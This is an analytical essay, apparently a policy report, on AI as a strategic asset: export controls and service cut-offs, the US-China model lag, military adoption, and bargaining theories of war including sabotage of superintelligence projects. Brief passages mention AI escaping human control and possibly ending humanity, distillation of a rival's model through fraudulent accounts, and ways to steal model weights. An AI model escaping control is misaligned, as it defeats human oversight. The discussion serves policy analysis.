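Wartime cut-offs can have effects within days. After President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled at the White House on 28 February 2025, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and then stopped sharing intelligence. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had also suspended Ukrainian users' access to the government's portal for commercial satellite images. The United States restored the aid and intelligence on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

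The suspension seems to have worked quickly as a bargaining tactic, although Ukraine was also under pressure from the loss of weapons and from European allies urging it to repair relations.

The military effect of the pause is disputed. Ukrainian forces were then holding part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russian troops recaptured Sudzha, the main town there, within days of the pause. A Ukrainian officer told Time magazine that it had led to hundreds of deaths. But Russian drones had been attacking the Ukrainians' main supply road for weeks, and many observers thought the Ukrainian position was already failing. The pause was so short, and so much else happened at the same time, that no one can isolate its effect.

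Ukraine could still buy radar images from the Finnish company ICEYE, and France said it would go on sharing intelligence. In January 2026 President Macron claimed that France now supplied two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, a claim outsiders can't check. But European satellites are a poor substitute for the American early warning of missile launches.

### Starlink cut-offs

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, connects Ukrainian headquarters, drones and artillery. In July 2025 Reuters reported that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in late September 2022. At least a hundred terminals reportedly went dark, and a Ukrainian official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk has separately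 acknowledged refusing to switch on coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet.

A later restriction hurt Russian troops, who had acquired Starlink terminals through intermediaries. In February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry began to allow only registered terminals to work in Ukraine, and Russian military bloggers complained of lost communications. Later that month, the news agency AFP analysed data from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) and found that Ukraine had retaken about 200 square kilometres in five days, its fastest gain since mid-2023.

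ISW thought the Ukrainians were probably exploiting Russian forces' loss of Starlink. This is the clearest sign so far that a cut-off can change events on a battlefield, but its effect can't be isolated, because Russia was also slowing down Telegram, a messaging service its own soldiers used, and Ukraine chose where and when to attack.

### Chip export controls

Withholding chips works much more slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running. Epoch AI's Li estimates that the world's total compute recently grew 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a country that held 10 per cent of the total and couldn't add any more would see its share fall to about 3.8 per cent after one year and 1.5 per cent after two. Its computers would be as fast as before, but its rivals could run far larger experiments.

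In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology. The Netherlands has kept the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, out of China since 2019.

Washington has repeatedly changed its limits on chip sales to China. Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied with the 2022 rules, and the Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked another weaker chip, the H20, but reversed the decision that summer. In January 2026 the department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, and began to consider them case by case. It capped China's purchases at half the volume sold in the United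 States and did not extend the new policy to Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips.

Chinese companies have also found ways round the rules. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's leading chips that year. Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries' data centres, and Huawei obtained large numbers of chip components from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC discovered the arrangement.

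Despite these leaks, the controls appear to limit how much compute China has. Epoch AI estimates that China has received only about a tenth of the compute added since 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Nobody knows how much China would have bought without the controls, so this share is not an exact measure of their effect.

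The controls have done less to hold back China's best models, which trail American ones by months. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules.

### State or firm

The government ordered Anthropic to shut off its models, but Musk reportedly cut Ukraine's coverage without a government order. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a test case of a company refusing its own government.

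Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on deciding for itself which lawful uses to make of them. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, as the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* recounts. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

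In June, with the case unresolved, officials and executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. The government had therefore failed to change the company's terms or to do without its products. Anthropic had kept its limits but risked losing federal business and had to defend itself in court.

One letter was enough to cut users off from Fable, but getting a model to do a new military task takes engineers months, and they can resign or do the work badly.

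The Pentagon responded by signing up SpaceX, OpenAI and Google for its classified networks, which made it less vulnerable to any one company's refusal. If each supplier had a 30 per cent chance of rejecting a particular use, the risk of having no model for that use would be 30 per cent with one supplier, but under 3 per cent with three that decided independently. The real risk with three is higher because the companies hire from the same pool of researchers, many of whom have similar objections. Google had already left Project Maven after its staff protested.

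Foreign governments depend on the companies' choices as well as Washington's, because a company that withholds a model from them can leave them as poorly informed as an export ban would. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that the institute would reportedly not get new models from OpenAI either.

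### The cost of using a chokepoint

When a state cuts off one customer, all the others see a greater chance that they could be next. Suppose a foreign bank would pay an extra $1 million a year to use a less capable domestic model, but would lose $20 million if its American model were cut off without warning. By the same rule as for acting on a forecast, switching is worthwhile once the bank thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 5 per cent. Before June 2026, few customers would have put the chance that high.

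Several American commentators made this criticism of the June order. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the order signalled to foreign buyers that they should not build their future on American AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argued that treating allies as adversaries pushed them towards developing their own AI. Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, who called the order a "massive wake-up call". Another Cohere executive told Axios that governments would use American AI where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere benefits if customers believe this, because it sells an alternative to American models.

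Governments acted less dramatically in the following months. While the June restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains. ENISA used OpenAI's models while it waited for Mythos, so its immediate substitute for one American model was another. Building domestic alternatives takes much longer, so a few months of behaviour can't show whether the warnings were right.

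The evidence of substitution is stronger for chips. American controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips were worse, and Beijing has since added to the pressure. When Washington opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, Chinese customs officers were reportedly told to keep the chips out, and officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. China was by then willing to forgo some computing power to protect its own chip industry, so lifting the controls would not simply undo their effect. Continued controls also help that industry by keeping out its best competitor.

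Other states can use chokepoints too. Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that the United States must prepare for no longer being the only country with such power. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars, missiles and many other machines. When China restricted exports in April 2025, some Western car factories had to stop production within weeks, and Washington soon agreed to relax several of its own restrictions in return for supplies.

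Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations therefore recommends using chokepoints sparingly and together with allies, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026). But a state that never carries out its threats will lose credibility. A narrow cut-off with clear conditions for ending it may be the best compromise, because customers who can see what triggered it have less reason to fear being next. The June order had a narrow trigger, but Anthropic's customers learned of it only after their models had stopped working.

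## How long a lead lasts

Cutting off a rival's access hurts the rival only until it has something as good, so a state that wants to do this needs to know how long its lead will last. Time is therefore a better measure of a lead than a test score. A navy can plan around a six-month lead, but knowing that its model scores three points higher is of little use for planning.

"Months behind" can mean either a lag or a lead. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, and the lead is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. Almost every published figure is a lag, because researchers can calculate a lag from past results but have to forecast a lead.

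### Counting the months between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and measures how long ago the best American model was still at or below that level. It found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to 2025, ranging from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

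Epoch AI reported in late May 2026 that open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese models, had trailed the best closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace a follower would need about seven months to gain 8 points. A follower that is four months behind can therefore need seven months to reach the leader's current level. This happens when the leader has just jumped ahead, because it was at the follower's level only recently but the follower still has a large gap to close.

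The American government's estimate is larger. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

On the scale CAISI uses to report ability, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

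DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. They differ from CAISI's estimate mostly because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro was six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a public set of science questions, but 34 points behind on CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or not, but not to tests they have never seen. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and may have an interest in showing that they work, but CAISI chose its tests before it had the results.

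On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model shook a comfortable belief in Washington that China was six to 12 months behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, scored Kimi K3 at 57 and Anthropic's Fable 5 at 60. No American model had scored above 56 until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so by Epoch AI's method the lag on this index was about five weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

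That conclusion was premature. The five-week lag counts only publicly released models, but selected organisations had been using Anthropic's comparable Mythos Preview since April. The result also depended on how hard the tests were. When Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of its index in September, the gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 doubled to six points. Fable 5 scored 50 and, according to the newsletter The Code, Kimi K3 scored 44.

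The lead varies even more between tasks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 came first in a test of building web pages, where people vote for the result they prefer. On Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, it got about 39 per cent right, while some American models came close to 90 per cent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. When asked to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

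Percentages are the least useful of the widely quoted figures. Stanford's AI Index described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", at 2.7 per cent in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Top Arena scores were around 1,500, so 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which means that people preferred the American model about 56 per cent of the time. In May 2023 the gap was over 300 points, according to scores in Fortune (2026), which means that people preferred the American model about 85 per cent of the time. Chinese models had caught up a great deal in pleasing users. But the percentage is arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to every score would cut it to 1.6 per cent without changing how often people preferred each model.

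The same caution applies to two other estimates of the gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a figure that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated for June from another benchmark, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives 3 per cent. Neither percentage can be converted into months. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind overall and probably six. Most of the careful measurements made in 2026 fit a lag of four to eight months, and the longer lags appear on unpublished tests and on long, difficult tasks.

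### How a follower closes the gap

Open-weight models make a capability available to everyone at once. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they lagged closed models on hacking by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. The United States' lead over China is therefore about as long as its lead over any country with enough chips to run a Chinese open-weight model.

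A developer can also distill a rival's stronger model, which means sending it a large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting some 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, the collection would have cost about $800,000, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has since accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. Distillation might explain why a model does better on familiar tests than on hard new ones, but tuning to benchmarks would also explain it.

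Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader but not overtake it, because the follower can only copy models that the leader lets people use. If a company keeps its best model to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, rivals can't distill that model.

A spy could steal the model itself. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model fit into about a terabyte, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A 2024 RAND study listed 38 ways to steal a model's parameters, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. The thief would catch up in one night, but would still need chips to run the model and would not have learned how to make the next one. Stolen know-how might be more valuable in the long run. In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems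 to benefit China.

Falling costs help followers too. In early June 2026, only two companies had a model that scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports that by 17 August an open-weight Chinese model had done so with 27 billion parameters, few enough to run on a powerful laptop. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released five months later. Prices are still falling. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) cites tests in which Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max cost about 60 per cent less per task than its predecessor.

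Finally, a rival may not need to match a capability if it can cheaply disrupt it, as when decoys fool a good detector. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that American satellite-guided Excalibur shells hit their targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later the figure was 6 per cent, because Russia, which had no comparable shell, had learned to jam the guidance.

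### What makes a lead grow

When research speeds up, a lag of the same length leaves the follower further behind. At double the pace, which METR estimates for Anthropic, a follower six months behind would be 14 index points behind instead of 7. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, writing that the lag is shorter than it used to be, "but the months are denser now".

A shortage of compute matters most once the follower has a good model. If two states have equally capable models but one has nine times the compute, that state can run nine times as many agents searching for software flaws or reading intercepted messages. If the other state's model needs only a third of the computing for each task, the first can run only three times as many. Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency for this reason, and their gains offset part of the shortage.

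Export controls and limits on distillation could also lengthen the lag. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that both were putting Chinese laboratories under pressure and that the gap could reach nine months. Chinese companies suggested the opposite. Alibaba had just announced that Qwen4-Max beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026). *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the head of the company behind the GLM models predicted it would have a model of Mythos's class before 2027, at most nine months after Mythos Preview. This is one of the few forecasts of a lead rather than a lag, though the company has a commercial interest in making it.

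### The claim that a lead could become permanent

Some people expect that a lead will one day stop shrinking. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of only months could be decisive. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors compared a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made a milder claim, that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

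A short lead could become much more important if AI automates AI research. If capability doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability. If automation cuts the doubling time to one month, a follower six months behind has less than 2 per cent. This assumes that the faster growth continues. A shortage of chips or experiments might slow it, and the follower would then catch up. The follower could also automate its own research or copy the leader's.

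Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI leads cannot last because capabilities spread within months, and cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. These figures are good evidence about the recent past, though percentages are an imperfect measure of the gap. They are little guide to a future in which the leader does a decade's research in 13 months.

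The leader must next turn better AI into weapons and defences. Amadori and colleagues list the options proponents have in mind, such as drone swarms, missile shields and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. Most of these have to be built in factories. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025 and plans to take seven years to reach 2,000 a year. Proponents reply that AI would automate the factories too, but somebody has to build the first automated factory with existing machines. Cyberattacks don't need factories, which makes them the most plausible option.

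The leader then has to disarm its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons, while suffering little damage itself. If a rival has 300 separately hidden warheads and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, about three survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 5 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require a 99.98 per cent chance of destroying each warhead. The chances of destroying all 300 are calculated as if each warhead's survival were independent of the others'. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable them all at once, but the attacker could never rehearse it on the real system and would risk losing its own cities if the attack failed.

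The state also has to keep control of the superintelligence throughout, because an AI that no one controls gives no state an advantage. Amadori and colleagues identify continued control as the assumption that separates the dominance doctrine from the view that such an AI would escape control and could end humanity. One of them, Andrea Miotti, runs a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, but the need for control does not depend on his views.

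If each of these four conditions has an even chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are, the chance of all four being met is about 6 per cent. That is too unlikely to plan on, but a rival government still could not ignore it.

### Why some inventions spread slowly

A state gets no military benefit from a model until its forces use it. The best-known theory of how militaries adopt innovations is adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It holds that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more money it takes and the more an organisation has to change to use it. The money is easier to find when civilian industry already makes the parts. Organisations change more easily if they are young, experiment a lot and define their main task broadly.

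A military advantage lasts longest when copying it takes both a lot of money and major reorganisation, as with aircraft carriers. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and a century later only a few navies operate large ones. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but an air force that already flies bombers can carry them without much reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but a group must recruit and train in a new way. Newer groups adopted it, while older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, never did.

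Military uses of AI range from easy to very hard to adopt. A chatbot for paperwork is cheap and changes little, so no state will keep a lead in it for long. The Pentagon's chatbot site, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and had more than a million users within about two months. A platform like Maven needs shared data and retrained staff. Replacing crewed fighters with swarms of drones would threaten the careers of the pilots who run air forces. The theory implies that the most durable advantages lie in the uses that are hardest to adopt, and the country with the best models may well be the first to fail at adopting them. Ding makes a similar argument about economies, but he measures success over decades, and a war may come sooner.

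### A follower that fields first

Suppose the leading state's laboratory produces a model in month 0 and its armed forces take 18 months to field it. A rival's laboratory produces an equal model nine months later, but the rival's forces field it in six months. The rival's troops therefore have their model in month 15, three months before the leader's troops have theirs. If every later generation follows the same pattern, the rival will field each one first even though its laboratory is nine months behind.

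In general, the leader's forces are ahead by *G* + *F*<sub>R</sub> − *F*<sub>L</sub> months, where *G* is the gap between the laboratories, *F*<sub>R</sub> is how long the rival takes to field a new capability, and *F*<sub>L</sub> is how long the leader takes.

| Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Who fields first, with a nine-month model gap |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 6 months | Rival, by 3 months |
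| 18 months | 12 months | Leader, by 3 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | Leader, by 3 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | Leader, by 14 months |

If the leader cuts its fielding time from 18 months to one, it gains 17 months, nearly twice the gap in models. The example treats fielding as a single date, so the table overstates the gain for an army that installs a model quickly but uses it badly.

### The Pentagon's 30 days

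The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 addresses the last row of that table. It tells officials to buy AI so that the department can deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive internal rules that cause delay. The strategy states that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend.

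Seven leading projects were due to give their first demonstrations by July 2026, but deadlines slipped. Replicator, an earlier programme announced in 2023, was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones by August 2025 but reportedly had only hundreds by then. Deadlines can speed up approvals, but they help less when the delay is in manufacturing or in getting software to work.

Testing is the other weakness. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons to 46 people, roughly half its previous staff. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, testers need about 300 uses in a row without a failure. Under the 30-day rule they would have to run ten tests a day, and start again with each new model. That is easy for software that summarises documents but close to impossible for a swarm that has to fly. Either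 the rule will not apply to the most important systems, or soldiers will end up testing them in combat.

One American advantage is that the military has used Maven at scale in a real war. By Horowitz's theory, rivals should find that experience harder to copy than the software.

### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military doctrine holds that war has moved from a mechanised stage to one based on information networks, and is now becoming "intelligentized", with AI used throughout command, weapons and logistics. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon. An army that expects AI to change the nature of war has a reason to reorganise for it, which in Horowitz's terms is the harder part of adopting a new technology.

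Procurement records show that China is putting the doctrine into practice. CSET found that the Chinese military awarded 2,857 AI-related contracts to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Many were young private firms rather than traditional state arms makers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models, while only one mentioned Alibaba's. Because such models are open-weight, a Chinese unit can install them on its own computers without asking the developer, and no foreign government can switch them off.

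A contract to buy a system, however, doesn't show that a brigade fights better with it. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours, but they did not show that the assessments were right.

Chinese officers' writing shows the difficulties more openly than the tenders do. In a 2024 study for CSET, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, many by military authors. The articles described a shortage of usable military data, weak sensors and networks, inadequate testing, and systems that commanders would not trust or that an enemy could deceive. American officers make most of the same complaints. A problem more specific to China is that it has hardly any combat data of its own to train on, because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

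The Chinese military press has also written for years about the "five incapables", a slogan for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software might help such commanders, as Beijing may hope, but it might also leave them approving plans they can't evaluate. Repeated purges since 2023 have removed many senior officers, including some responsible for buying equipment, and their successors have good reason to avoid bold experiments.

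Neither the Chinese nor the American military publishes how long it takes to field a new model. If Chinese models are eight months behind American ones, Chinese forces would have to adopt each model more than eight months faster than American forces do to field the same capability first. No public evidence shows that they can.

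## How unequal advantages affect the risk of war

A state that expects a rival's AI to overtake its own may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Thucydides similarly attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power. But war harms both sides, so both would do better to agree on roughly what the war would have decided. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what stops governments from making such a deal.

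### Why a deal should exist

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth $100 billion. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side $20 billion. Fighting is worth $30 billion to each side on average, so both gain from any peaceful split that gives each between $30 billion and $70 billion.

Rational governments can miss such a deal if they misjudge each other. Suppose one government believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other puts its own chance at 70 per cent. The first will insist on at least $60 billion and the second on at least $50 billion, which together is more than there is to share. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Proving an advantage can also destroy it. If a government shows that it can break into its rival's command network, the rival will repair the flaw.

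The other obstacle is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no court can hold it to a bargain it made when it was weak. Fearon also considered prizes that cannot be divided, but *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that these create a commitment problem too. Two states could draw lots for such a prize, weighted by their chances of winning a war. Both would prefer this to fighting, but the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

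### When a declining state prefers war

A simple model shows when the commitment problem leads to war. The disputed prize yields a benefit of 1 each year, and the winner of a war keeps it for good. The declining state wins with probability *p* if it fights now and *q* if it fights next year or later. War lowers each side's payoff by *c* every year from then on. The discount factor *d* measures how much a benefit next year counts compared with the same benefit now. The rising state makes the offers and never offers more than it needs to avoid a war.

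Fighting now is worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) to the declining state. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could then get by fighting. The declining state therefore prefers war now if

(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *d*(*q* − *c*)/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to

*p* − *dq* > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*)

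With *d* at 0.9, *c* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.12 and the results are as follows.

| Chance of winning next year | Value of war now | Most that peace can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 0.35 | 3 | 2.35 | War |
| 0.20 | 3 | 1 | War |

The speed of the decline matters more than its total size. If the chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in one year, the declining state fights. If it falls by 0.05 a year for six years, the state ends up just as weak but never has a reason to fight, because each year's loss is small enough for the rising state to compensate for. In the first year, this compensation requires three quarters of the prize.

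The result also depends on which side makes the offers in negotiations. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In his 2006 model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps that saving. The right-hand side of the condition then becomes (1 − *d*) + *c*(1 + *d*), or 0.48, and even the sudden fall to 0.2 does not cause a war. If war costs only 0.1 a year, the sudden fall causes war whichever side makes the offers, while the fall to 0.45 does not cause war in either case.

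In Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, the rising state makes the offers, as in the table. Powell concedes that the shifts in power the theory requires may seem implausibly large, partly because a state that is losing ground can spend more on arms. Outside help also makes peace easier. For example, a rising state that borrows from a third country can pay its rival more now instead of making promises about the future.

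The model assumes that fighting is a believable option, which requires *c* to be no larger than *q*. The damage from a war between nuclear powers could far exceed the value of any prize, and the United States never attacked the Soviet Union to stop its nuclear buildup. President Eisenhower did consider it, writing in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A nuclear-armed state would have more reason to fight if it expected a rival's AI to make its own weapons useless.

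### Sudden gains and hidden laboratories

Pruet and colleagues describe two ways AI could change the balance between a leading state and a lagging one. If capabilities improve gradually as resources grow, the lagging state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they improve abruptly and soon give the leader a decisive advantage, the lagging state has a much stronger reason to cripple the leader's AI programme first. These two cases correspond to the small and large falls in the table. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any state has built it.

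A sudden advance in a laboratory does not necessarily cause a sudden shift in military power, because states take time to field technology and build weapons. These delays spread the shift over more periods, which by the model's logic makes war less likely. Cyberattacks are the main exception, since a state can use a newly discovered software flaw at once.

Secrecy makes a sudden shift more dangerous because the declining state has to guess whether one is coming. Suppose the declining state in the model expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.45, but thinks a hidden breakthrough might cut it to 0.2. It will prefer war if it puts the chance of a breakthrough above one in nine. If it expects no decline without a breakthrough, the threshold is about one in four. The rising state cannot reassure it by denying a breakthrough, because it would also deny a real one.

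Governments could easily reach such estimates about AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of them are often inaccurate. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic make estimating them even harder for foreign analysts. Political rhetoric, such as President Trump's claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which the paper quotes, adds to the fear.

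### Better information and clear superiority

Better information should prevent wars that start from misjudgement. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, far fewer than the United States was building. This removed a reason for panic in Washington, but American officials then publicly announced their superiority, which some historians think helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba.

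AI could improve on those satellites. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might help states monitor arms control agreements, reduce misperception and make binding commitments. Binding commitments would be the most valuable because they would solve the problem that information alone cannot, but nobody has yet shown how an AI system could hold a government to a promise it no longer wants to keep.

Information can also make war more likely. Pruet and colleagues warn that a government with a better picture of its rival may become confident of victory and take more risks. This is most dangerous when the picture is detailed but incomplete. A government may use a model to locate thousands of targets but still not know how long the other side will keep fighting after losing them, as the United States found in Iran.

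Even accurate information can lead to war if it reveals an opponent whose demands a state will not meet. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. As British leaders learned more about Hitler's aims, they became more certain that no concession they could accept would satisfy him.

Clear superiority may keep the peace because the weaker side can see that it would lose. Power transition theory, which A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested in 1980, holds that great wars are most likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches equality with the leading state. But bargaining theory suggests that a stable imbalance is no more dangerous than stable equality, because in either case the two sides can reach a deal that reflects their relative strength. The danger comes while a state is gaining superiority. A superior state may also demand more, or expect to lose so little in a war that it makes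 less effort to avoid one. Where superiority does bring peace, the weaker state may therefore have to keep making concessions.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, every state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt it makes to build superintelligence, so none tries.

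A rival would first spy on the project and then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' computers or power supply, and finally bomb the centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like MAIM already exists because data centres are so vulnerable. They want states to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections.

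In the bargaining model, sabotage gives a declining state a less destructive option than war. If it can turn one sudden loss of power into several small ones, it no longer has a reason to fight. But it has to notice its rival's bid for dominance in time, and critics doubt that it could. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, has argued that the decisive advance may be a new algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. A state could miss the advance until it is too late, or attack a rival over a false alarm. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that leading AI companies are easy to spy on, and that deterrence does not require certainty.

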